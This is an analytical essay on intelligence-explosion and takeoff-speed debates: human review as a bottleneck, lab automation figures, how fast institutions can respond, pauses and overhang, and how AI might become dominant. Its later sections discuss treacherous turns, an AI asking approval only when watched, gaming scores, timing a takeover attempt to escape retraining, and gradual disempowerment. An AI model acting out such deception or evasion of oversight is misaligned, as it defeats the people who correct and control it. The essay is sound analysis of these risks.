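Full automation may never quite arrive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research in which AI takes over a growing share of the tasks but never all of them. A self-sustaining acceleration then needs two things. AI must become cheaper to run fast enough, or the same computers have to cover more and more tasks. It must also take on new tasks fast enough, or the remaining human work holds everything up. However cheap AI becomes, research can't exceed this ceiling:

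L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

L is what the human researchers could do alone, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ (sigma) measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, with 0 meaning not at all. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 times what the human researchers could do alone when σ is 0, and about 370 times when σ is 0.61.

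Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published evidence. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The only obstacle was slow progress in making AI cheaper in 37% of the simulations, and human tasks that were hard to automate in 7%. So if people stay essential only because AI hasn't learned to replace them, they probably won't stay essential long enough to prevent an explosion.

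People could, however, reserve some tasks for themselves even after AI had learned to do them. In Tadepalli's model, that would fix the ceiling, and growth would eventually slow because each gain is harder to find than the last. If people reserved 5% of the tasks, the ceiling would be 20 times human research with σ at 0 and over 2,000 times with σ at 0.61, which would offer very little protection. But a required approval is much closer to the case where σ is 0, since no amount of extra coding can make up for a missing approval.

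A small restriction could also prevent a self-sustaining acceleration if AI is close to the threshold for one. At Tadepalli's central estimate, lowering the returns from cheaper AI by about 6% would be enough. But estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper differ by a factor of ten, so nobody could tell whether a 6% cut had worked.

### The price of a human review

A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much a review slows a single research cycle. If h is the share of the original cycle that people spend on review, and AI makes everything else s times as fast, then:

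speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Suppose a cycle takes 100 days, 10 of them for human review. If AI does the other 90 days' work a hundred times as fast, that work takes 0.9 days and the whole cycle takes 10.9 days, which is only about 9 times as fast as before. If review takes one day instead of ten, the cycle takes 1.9 days and is about 50 times as fast.

| Human review as a share of the original cycle | Rest is 10 times as fast | Rest is 100 times as fast | Rest is 1,000 times as fast |
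|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Even a modest amount of human review greatly slows fast AI research. If review makes up 10% of the work, an AI that works a thousand times as fast as people speeds up research only slightly more than one that works a hundred times as fast.

For the same reason, cutting the review becomes very tempting as AI improves, which is also when a mistake would do the most damage. Before AI speeds anything up, a company that cuts its review from ten days to one shortens its cycle from 100 days to 91. Once AI does the other 90 days of work a hundred times as fast, the same cut makes the company more than five times as fast as a rival that keeps the ten-day review.

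The formula treats review as a fixed delay during which everything else stops. In practice, reviewers can check one project while the AI works on another, and use AI to help them read. But AI can also give them much more to check, as has already happened at Anthropic. By May 2026, Claude, the company's AI, was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its systems, and human code review had become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

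### What the companies have measured

According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic divided the work into 378 kinds of task. Anthropic weighted each kind by the time staff spend on it and rated how far AI had automated it.

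In its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the share rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) points out that they failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

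Those are steep rises for five and seven months, but neither company is measuring the speed of AI progress. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that overall progress probably won't keep up with such figures, because the tasks AI does worst will take up more of the researchers' time. The figures also don't show how long people spend checking finished work, so nobody can work out h from them.

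These figures also don't show how important the agents' work is. In the September report, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. An AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

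The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as they would have made in about two years at the earlier pace. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

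If METR is right, AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. The table gives the same speedup when half of the cycle becomes ten times as fast and the other half doesn't change. The comparison is crude, and the unchanged half would include waits for computers as well as for people. But it shows how AI could do a large share of the work while the pace of progress only about doubled, and how much speed a company could gain by shrinking the unchanged half.

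OpenAI's September report gives a rare measurement of what happens when a company limits its own research. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI added security restrictions on work with its Astra model. In the following week, the computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the amount for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. The restrictions slowed work on the model that worried OpenAI but removed little optimisation power from the company as a whole.

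Companies still choose for themselves which of these figures to publish, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard ones.

### Will people remain the bottleneck?

In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argued that Anthropic's figures don't imply that an intelligence explosion is anywhere close. People can delegate a task without automating it, automate a task without automating the whole process, and automate a process without making faster progress. Recursive self-improvement is a further step, and an intelligence explosion is a step beyond that.

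Narayanan cites software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people expected an explosion of new software once AI could write nearly all the code. AI now does this at many companies. These companies release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that their customers are much better off. Science may have a similar problem. Individual researchers are producing more while collective progress has slowed by most measures, and AI could make this worse if everyone gets ideas from the same few models.

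Narayanan therefore expects a human bottleneck to last. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it as a task, they can hand it to AI. They are left with the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. The level for full autonomy on Anthropic's scale, which is above the one that reached 26%, is still at 0%.

The precedent is useful, but it involves software for customers, where someone has to find out what the customers want. AI research has clearer measures of success. The rise from 1% to 26% in five months suggests that the range of work people can hand over is growing quickly. If METR's assessment is right, automation has increased and progress on benchmarks has also sped up.

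Narayanan also thinks the bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, as long as the overall process has enough points where they can understand and correct it. Fully closed-loop self-improvement could remove those points, so Narayanan would regulate that loop rather than limit computing power. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote, Narayanan had also said that the idea of AI as a normal technology holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

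Whether the human bottleneck will last is a separate question from whether people should keep it. A rule requiring human involvement matters only once AI can do the connecting work, because until then people are needed anyway. At that point companies have a strong reason to resist the rule, since by Amdahl's law the remaining human steps would limit how much faster the whole process could get.

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk, the AI researcher John Schulman proposes building AI systems that limit their own autonomy. The AI would have to get a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks. To ensure this, the AI might need to teach the person the background and even quiz them on it.

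Approval of this kind would add a lot of time, but research could still be very fast. Suppose an AI does a 40-hour project in 24 minutes and then spends two hours explaining it to someone. The project is finished about 17 times as fast as before. If the AI had to stop for a two-hour explanation at ten points, the project would take over 20 hours and the gain would be less than twofold. The size of the slowdown therefore depends almost entirely on which actions count as consequential.

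Schulman calls the proposal deeply flawed. People would press for its removal because it slows things down, and regulators might stretch it to protect jobs, as in New York, where the union has kept conductors on the subway. The proposal also relies on the AI to enforce the rule on itself. Schulman is describing a world where AI already does roughly what people intend, so the proposal would do little against a misaligned system that had learned to ask for approval only when someone was watching.

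### Forecasts

Forecasters who have seen the same figures still disagree about what they imply. The writer and futurist Ramez Naam argued the sceptical side in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* in September 2026. Nathan Lambert takes a similar view in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepts that self-improvement is real and that AI tools are making AI research much easier, but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff.

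The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) admits that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics still can't edit his videos. But he thinks AI needs to become good at only one narrow thing, AI research, because advances there make models better at everything else. He imagines a single year bringing as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

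Much of this depends on the claim that AI research, like mathematics, has results that a computer can check. Patel's main example is pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han also compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

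If Patel is right, people could safely do less of the work, because reading a score takes far less time than judging an idea. Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the job, and that an AI will learn to game a badly chosen score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss, in particular, doesn't depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave honestly. A person who watched only the loss could miss a dangerous change in behaviour.

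Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

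## Does the argument assume the slow takeoff it sets out to prove?

People can respond to a danger by imposing a review or an approval period only if the takeoff is already slow enough to give them time. This is awkward for the monitoring objection, which holds that the takeoff will be slow because people will push back.

If an AI went from human ability to dominance in one weekend, no court or parliament would meet during its rise, and most of the staff who might have noticed would be at home. Anyone who argues that courts and parliaments would prevent this is assuming that the rise would last long enough for them to act.

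### A charge that works in both directions

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Fodor accuses Bostrom of circular reasoning, because Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are plausible only if some key part of the takeoff is already assumed to be fast. For instance, Bostrom imagines an AI with two parts, one of which adds nothing to overall performance until it passes a threshold, at which point performance jumps. Fodor replies that the jump takes days only if that part improves within days, which is what Bostrom was supposed to show. Bostrom also suggests that the distance between a dim human and Einstein may be tiny on the full scale of possible intelligence. Fodor answers, in effect, that the size of the distance doesn't tell us how long an AI would take to cross it.

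The same charge applies to Fodor's argument about courts and bureaucracies. They can delay an AI only if it needs a long time to grow strong enough to defy them. If it needed only a week, the bureaucracies would barely have started to respond.

Much of Fodor's case survives this objection because it doesn't depend on human resistance. Experiments take time to run and factories take time to build, even if nobody objects. Engineers need trial and error to make an AI's many parts work together, and extra computers help only if the work can be divided among them. Until AI reaches human level, its development also depends on people working at human speed. If obstacles like these delay an AI by a year, regulators can use that year to delay it further. So human resistance can prolong a takeoff that something else has already slowed, but it can't rule out a fast one by itself.

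The best-known statement of the opposite view, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), has a similar gap. Yudkowsky argues that a self-improving AI could grow in ability very quickly by human standards. He infers that strategies that depend on humans "reacting to and restraining or punishing AIs" will probably fail in the long run, and that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could largely determine the future. Amadori and colleagues still cite this thesis to support the view that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre any human effort to control it.

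Yudkowsky concludes that people won't be able to restrain a takeoff by reacting to it. This follows from his premise that takeoff will be fast, so it can't also be evidence for that premise. If takeoff is slow, people might be able to restrain it. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about how fast takeoff will be.

Yudkowsky saw that a debate like this can become circular. Someone says an intelligence explosion doesn't matter because monitoring would prevent it, then says doubts about monitoring don't matter because an explosion is impossible. To avoid this, he proposed working out how fast AI could improve if nobody interfered before considering monitoring.

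He began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction doubled in strength every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes, or about 14 doublings. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same growth per generation, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. An equally watchful team with the same control rod could not have pushed it in quickly enough.

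Yudkowsky didn't mean the reactor as an analogy for AI, and AI differs from it in two important ways. Fermi had calculated beforehand which layer of uranium would make the reaction sustain itself, but AI researchers have no such calculation. An AI might also resist attempts to restrain it, which uranium doesn't do.

### The speed of control

Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), calls the difference in speed between computation and control a "cybernetic gap". A controller, whether a thermostat or a government, has to measure something, decide what to do and make a correction. If a helmsman corrects too late, the boat swings from side to side. If the delay is long enough, the steering may be worse than none, because the helmsman is responding to a course the boat has already left. The difficulty depends on relative speed, so if the boat and the helmsman both became ten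 times as fast, the boat would be no harder to steer.

Sandberg's political example is an empire with a rebellious province. If the emperor's army takes longer to arrive than the rebels take to raise one, the empire can't hold the province. It can avoid this by letting local governors act without asking the capital. Similarly, a safety team that is allowed to stop an experiment itself can respond much sooner than one that has to ask the board.

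AI could widen this gap in many parts of public life at once, because it may speed up technology without speeding up the people who have to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the events of the last century happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

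How long a takeoff lasts therefore determines which responses are possible and how often people can try them. The table shows how many times in a row people could complete each response during one takeoff from each of Bostrom's classes. The response times are guesses.

| Response | Assumed response time | Fast: two days | Moderate: one year | Slow: twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer ends a run | 6 hours | 8 | Over 1,000 | Over 29,000 |
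| Court order | 1 week | 0 | 52 | Over 1,000 |
| International sanctions | 3 months | 0 | 4 | 80 |
| New treaty | 3 years | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In a two-day takeoff, only the developer has time to act. A year-long takeoff allows four rounds of sanctions, which isn't many if the first two fail. Sandberg points out that in a medium-speed takeoff, the most useful actions are those people have planned beforehand and can start quickly.

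The same delay also lets AI advance further when progress is faster. Suppose AI research runs at ten times today's pace, which by Chan and colleagues' calculation could happen within about a year and a half of full automation. A government spends two weeks noticing that something is wrong, four weeks understanding it, five deciding what to do and two doing it. In those three months AI advances as much as it would in about two and a half years at today's pace, so the government now faces a far more advanced system than the one its plan was made for.

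The government would have to get through all four stages in about nine days to fall behind by only three months of progress at today's pace. It would have even less time if research sped up further in the meantime.

### Two ways it could go

The same institutions could succeed or fail depending on when they start. Suppose a government needs three months to agree on and impose each new limit, and each limit halves the pace of AI research.

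If the government starts when the pace of research is doubling every six months, it can impose two limits in the time one doubling takes. After six months, research is half as fast as when the government began. Slower research also takes longer to speed up again, so the government has more time to prepare the next limit, check whether the last one worked and correct its mistakes.

If the government starts when the pace of research is doubling every six weeks, the pace doubles twice in the three months before the first limit takes effect. The limit halves the pace, but research is still going twice as fast as when the government began. The next doublings come sooner, so the second limit achieves even less. In this example, the government has to start before the doubling time falls below its three-month response time.

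Restraint tends to leave time for more restraint if it starts early, and to fall further behind the research if it starts late. This may be why people with similar opinions of governments can expect opposite results if they disagree even slightly about when governments will start, or about how quickly research will be speeding up by then.

Neither outcome is permanent. A government can repeal its limits, and a shortage of chips could end the acceleration. If the returns to research effort fell below 1, even a slow government could eventually catch up.

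### Restraint that doesn't have to react

The monitoring objection doesn't have to assume a slow takeoff if the restraint is in place before the acceleration begins. A rule that requires a month's approval before an AI trains its successor has no response time, because nobody has to notice anything for it to apply. Sandberg gives the example of compulsory delays on stock exchanges, which some people have proposed to stop very fast trading. The objection does still assume that people will adopt such rules in time and enforce them.

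Humans would have to accept the drawbacks of restraint before the danger was obvious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some measures are feasible only in advance, including agreements to share power and reforms of slow-moving institutions. An agreement to share power is easier to reach while nobody knows who will have it.

Automatic triggers are another way to avoid assuming a slow takeoff, because they don't wait for anyone to decide. Japan's earthquake warning system, for example, stops trains when it detects a tremor, before the shaking reaches them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes something similar for AI, a "Compute Pause Button". States would set up the technical and legal means in advance to block training runs above a set amount of computing power, and the proposal discusses which measurements could trigger a pause.

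Choosing what to measure is hard. Sandberg explains that a circuit breaker needs a measurement that crosses its limit whenever there is danger and only then. False alarms will tempt people to switch the breaker off, and missed dangers will give them a false sense of security. The size of a training run is fairly easy to define, but a company might make a dangerous advance by improving its software without a larger run.

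People could also use AI for oversight, so that oversight speeds up along with the AI. An AI monitor could read every line that a thousand AI researchers wrote, as they wrote it. This would shorten detection, and perhaps understanding, but a parliament would still have to vote. In the three-month example, cutting detection and understanding from six weeks to one day would still leave seven weeks of deciding and doing, during which AI would make well over a year of progress at today's pace. A company could save more time by letting the monitor stop work by itself, if it trusted the monitor to do so.

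This solution also brings back some of the original problem. Developers would use an AI they already trust to check the next one, and this works best if the next one is only slightly more capable. If abilities jump between versions, the trusted AI may be unable to interpret the new one's behavior. AI oversight can therefore control a gradual takeoff more easily than a sudden one.

### Slowing a takeoff and postponing it

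A limit slows a takeoff if it makes the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence take longer. If the transition starts later but takes no longer than it otherwise would have, the limit only postpones the takeoff. For example, a five-year ban followed by a two-day takeoff would give people five more years to prepare, but no more time to react once the takeoff began.

The usual worry is that chips would pile up during a pause, creating what AI researchers call an overhang of unused computing power. When the pause ended, developers could immediately train much larger models, and progress might be extremely fast until it returned to its old trend.

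The chip supply is growing fast enough to make this a serious concern. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the 2.5-fold growth continued through a two-year pause, companies would be buying about six times as much computing power each quarter at the end as at the start.

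For example, suppose that researchers' total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, and that progress depends only on how much computing they have done so far. They stop for one year, then resume with all the computing power they have by then. They would fit the next two years' worth of progress into about 15 months. A model they would otherwise have finished two years after the pause began would be less than three months late.

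The calculation makes catching up too easy, because progress also depends on people, ideas and experiments that take a fixed time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities after a pause. Developers could catch up with the curve they would have followed, or they could resume at the old rate and stay behind by the length of the pause. It places the truth somewhere between these but leaves open where.

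Even if developers catch up almost completely after a pause, they don't reach any stage earlier than they would have without it. The objection to pausing is that the stages would come closer together, leaving people less time to react between them.

Several things could keep the overhang small. A pause could cover making chips as well as using them, and chip making depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries. Governments could lift the limits a step at a time. Demand for chips might also fall. Epoch AI's figures show that it surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and companies might buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to build better models, though they would still need some to run the old ones.

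In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger found no clear case. This is only weak evidence against the worry about an overhang in AI, because few technologies have faced a worldwide ban while one of their main ingredients kept getting cheaper. Fodor also doubted that developers would leave much hardware unused, since they would be passing up money. That is a good reason not to expect an overhang to arise by accident, but a legal limit would create one by design.

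Know-how can also accumulate during a pause. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) went through a catalogue of past AI inventions and checked how many would have been possible under various caps on computing power. It concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow the invention of better methods. Caps set at a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power used to train the leading models of 2025 might have more effect. Under a looser cap, developers could come out of a pause with better methods as well as more chips.

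A long pause may also become harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower who both comply while computing power keeps growing. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years of compliance, it would need only 5.7, which leaves less than half as much time to discover cheating. The result is almost the same whether a takeoff at full speed would last 18 months or 36.

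### Whether slower is safer

People who raise the monitoring objection usually assume that a slower takeoff would be good, because people would have longer to learn and react. Some who accept this would still rather speed AI up now.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that many at the company think the safest combination is a takeoff that starts soon and goes slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning, although its two authors don't fully accept it. If developers use the available chips now, they will leave less of an overhang later. Only a handful of companies lead the field, so they can coordinate more easily than a larger group could. And a month during the takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can study real systems and governments tend to legislate in response to what they have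 seen.

One reader guessed that a pause gains six months now but loses three months later. On that guess, pausing is a mistake if a month during the takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month before it. Another reader guessed that it is worth ten times as much for safety research. A third objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. If the technology permits a fast takeoff, a company that hurried will have used up the time for preparation and gained nothing. The argument against pausing is also suspiciously convenient for a company that wants to build AI quickly.

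A slow takeoff also has disadvantages. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of a debate between the two, notes that it would leave many governments and companies competing, with nobody in charge of the result. In a fast takeoff, one careful developer could in principle get everything right without persuading anyone else, though it would have no practice and little warning.

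Restraint can also slow the wrong things. In that debate Yudkowsky expected regulators to hold up useful products such as self-driving cars, while research on the most dangerous systems went ahead without permission. People would then see less change than was happening, so the takeoff would look more sudden when it came.

Sandberg, following Bostrom, distinguishes state risks from transition risks. A state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, lasts as long as a dangerous situation does, so people reduce it by getting out of the situation sooner. A transition risk comes from moving to a new situation, and people reduce it by taking longer to prepare. Superintelligence is a transition risk, but a world full of AI that can help make weapons and isn't yet good at stopping them is a state risk, and a slower takeoff would prolong it.

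*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) combines the two kinds of risk in one model. If computing power doesn't grow, a pause in which nobody learns anything raises the total risk, because the company spends longer with a model that is already somewhat dangerous. If computing power grows, the company passes through the later, more dangerous stages more quickly after the pause. An early pause then lowers the total risk, but one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. This result assumes the risk of moving to a new stage grows only in proportion to speed. If the risk grows faster than that, even an early pause could raise the total risk, because the company catches up quickly afterward.

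## Could an AI become dominant without people noticing or objecting?

Approval periods, sanctions and pauses all depend on somebody wanting to restrain an AI, and hardly anybody might want to in two situations. An AI could behave well until it was strong enough to win, so people would see no reason to stop it. Or people could watch AI take over one decision after another and not object because it was serving them well.

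### An AI that behaves well until it can win

Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and gets better at cooperating as it gets cleverer, but acts against people without warning once it is strong enough. He argues that almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off, so an AI with bad aims has as much reason to behave well as one with good aims. Employers have a similar problem with new staff on probation, since honest and dishonest people both want to keep the job.

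AI's safety record would look reassuring for a long time. A smarter self-driving car has fewer crashes, and a smarter drone hits fewer unintended targets. By the time AI became able to become dominant, people who had warned about it would have been wrong for years, and whole industries would depend on it. Bostrom thought that greater intelligence makes an AI safer up to some point and more dangerous after it, so experience from before that point would be a poor guide to what happens afterward.

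Tests of behaviour can only partly reduce the risk that a dangerous AI goes unnoticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI has an 80% chance of being safe, a 15% chance of being dangerous but clumsy, and a 5% chance of being dangerous and good at seeming safe. Each test catches a clumsy system half the time and never catches a skilled one. If the AI passes ten tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to about 6%, because a clumsy system would almost certainly have failed by then. If it passes another thousand, the chance is still about 6%. To lower it further, developers would need another kind of evidence, perhaps from examining the AI's internal workings.

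Critics are right that no amount of good behaviour could disprove the theory, and that by its logic a dangerous AI might already exist. But good behaviour still lowers the estimated danger, by more than two-thirds in the example. How much danger remains depends on the starting estimate of 5%, which nobody knows how to measure.

Some treacherous turns wouldn't involve any earlier deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it discovers that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this goal better. Until then, even a perfect lie detector would find nothing, because the AI has no hidden plan.

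### Would a clumsier system give a warning?

The usual reply is that some AI systems between harmless and unbeatable would be clever enough to try deceiving people but not clever enough to get away with it, and that everyone would learn of the danger from their failures.

In *Superintelligence*, a review article that shares its title with Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accepted that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but saw no reason to think one especially likely. Goertzel, who was trying to build human-level AI, suggested looking for such turns in weaker systems and finding out what causes them. He also objected to an argument he had often heard from people at Yudkowsky's institute, that a mind picked at random from all possible minds almost certainly wouldn't care about humans. He replied that developers build and teach minds rather than picking them at random.

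Developers now do much of the testing that Goertzel suggested. By 2025 they had seen some deception in leading models, and looking for it had become a standard part of safety testing. This is what the early-warning reply predicts, since the deception came from systems that were nowhere near able to take over. But recent models often suspect they are being tested, so good results are hard to interpret.

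A capable AI might also have little reason to try to take control early. Suppose it would have a 10% chance of succeeding today and a 90% chance in two years. It would do better to wait if it had more than about an 11% chance (10 ÷ 90) of lasting that long without its developers replacing or retraining it. Developers replace their models often, so an AI with bad aims might well try early, which would warn people. But if it expected its successors to have the same aims, it could leave the attempt to them.

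An AI that cares only about the near future has no reason to wait. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives the example of a chess player who cares only about winning the current timed game and so shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to become a better player. Grace also doubts that useful AI has to pursue its goals relentlessly. An AI could plan Walmart's strategy very well without looking for every conceivable way to raise profits, and most companies would probably prefer such an AI.

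For a treacherous turn to happen, an AI must have lasting aims that conflict with people's, or acquire a harmful way of pursuing its aims just as it becomes too strong to stop. If it is hiding those aims, it must also keep up its good behaviour in every copy and every conversation. That would be difficult for a system that has only just become intelligent enough to understand why it should.

The early-warning reply works only if enough time passes between the first system that tries to deceive people and the first that succeeds. That time depends on how fast software is improving. If the gap were two doublings of software quality, it would last about eight months at the start of Chan and colleagues' calculation and less than a month by the ninth doubling. People would also have to draw the right lesson from what they saw. If developers trained away the behaviour they had caught but not its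 cause, the next system might look better without being any safer.

### When nobody has to hide anything

A real contest might never look like humans against AI, with the clear sides usually shown in films. Signs of danger are usually ambiguous, and people who raise the alarm risk looking foolish. Even a government that was 90% sure an AI was dangerous might not close down an industry, although a person who was 90% sure of a fire would leave the building.

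People would also not make the decision as a single group. Some companies, voters and countries would be benefiting from the AI and would defend it, much as colonial armies found local allies. On this view, the date that matters is when attempts to remove the AI would start to fail, which could be years before it visibly takes charge.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from MIRI, explains how AI could become dominant without doing anything hostile. In 2016 Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy for cooling its servers by 40%. A saving like that is remarkable at first, but people soon come to expect it. The same could happen with saving lives. If a hospital uses AI to save 200 patients a week instead of 100, removing the AI feels like killing 100 patients a week rather than going back to normal.

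People also tend to give the most work to the best AI they can get. If an AI becomes powerful enough to threaten everybody, it will probably be one of the most useful systems available, so it will already be running a good part of the economy. Checking its decisions would be expensive. The essay compares two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI. One has a team that tries to understand every trade before making it, and the other does what the AI recommends. If the AI is better than human traders, the firm that doesn't check can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and earn far more.

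Switching off such an AI would do harm, and according to the essay, people probably would not agree to it. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute. A real blackout in New York in 2003 lasted 29 hours and may have killed as many as 90 people, and some 700 died when the Texas grid failed in 2021. A leader who wanted to impose similar disruption by switching off an AI would first have to convince people that the AI was a real danger.

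The Edison story is weak evidence, because few people would risk lives for a tribute. In the spring of 2020, governments across much of the world closed schools and businesses within weeks to slow the spread of Covid-19, at enormous economic cost. But people could see hospitals filling up, and a slow transfer of control to a helpful AI might never produce such a visible sign of danger.

Institutions have also been slower to hand over important decisions than the essay suggests. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a list they compiled of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complicated tools can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a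 dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks of this kind to discourage people from giving up too much control. That works as long as the AI makes visible mistakes. But the MIRI essay is about AI that works better than the people it replaces, and a hospital has much less reason to be careful with a tool that keeps saving patients.

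### Losing control a little at a time

Researchers call it gradual disempowerment when people lose influence step by step, without any AI seizing it from them. Part of the worry is that institutions would have less reason to serve people they no longer need. Governments now need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, which gives ordinary people some power over both even when nobody consults them. If AI did the work and the fighting, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily.

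Grace lists two main ways AI could come to control the future: by gradually building up power and resources, or by rapidly destroying humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a similar distinction by the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, between "decisive" risks, such as an open AI takeover, and "accumulative" ones, in which damage to political and economic systems builds up. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about slow damage, but they expect it to come from companies and people using AI for their own ends. They think it is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

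Control could pass to AI openly and with people's consent, much as it passes from one generation to the next. Older people retire without anyone conspiring against them, the world changes in ways they may not like, and eventually others make the important decisions. People might even give AI systems legal rights, after which they couldn't simply replace a system they disliked.

A good economic objection to this is that if an AI were visibly gaining money and power, people would train another to do the same work without taking a share. Developers can copy AI systems cheaply, so competition should push the price of AI labour down towards the cost of the computers, making it hard for an AI to get rich from its wages. But people might try to build an AI that did exactly what they wanted, fail, and settle for one that mostly did.

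Much then depends on whether people make that compromise once or keep making it. If they lose 10% of their control when they first hand work over to AI and nothing afterwards, they still have 90% a century later. But if they lose 2% of what remains every year, they have 82% after ten years, 36% after fifty and 13% after a hundred. In the early years it would be almost impossible to tell a single loss from a continuing one, and a loss of 2% a year is too small to start a protest movement.

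Human control would keep falling if each generation of AI passed its faults on to the next, but it would level off if each generation instead helped people find and correct the next one's faults. Optimists think a mostly obedient AI would greatly help people build a more obedient one, and that a few years of such help might achieve a great deal. They also expect governments to object strongly to powerful systems that their citizens don't control. Pessimists doubt that perfectly obedient AI is possible, so they expect some fault to go uncaught in each generation.

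People also disagree about how bad the result would be. Humans already differ in what they value, and Grace points out that an AI whose values fell within that range might produce a future no worse than one left to other people. A darker possibility is that an economy run by and for machines would use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. People would have brought this about through many small choices made for convenience, without ever voting for the outcome.

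### Could AI talk people out of resisting?

If people began to object, an AI might try to change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would do little better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. They think skilled people already persuade about as well as anyone could, because so much of the outcome depends on chance.

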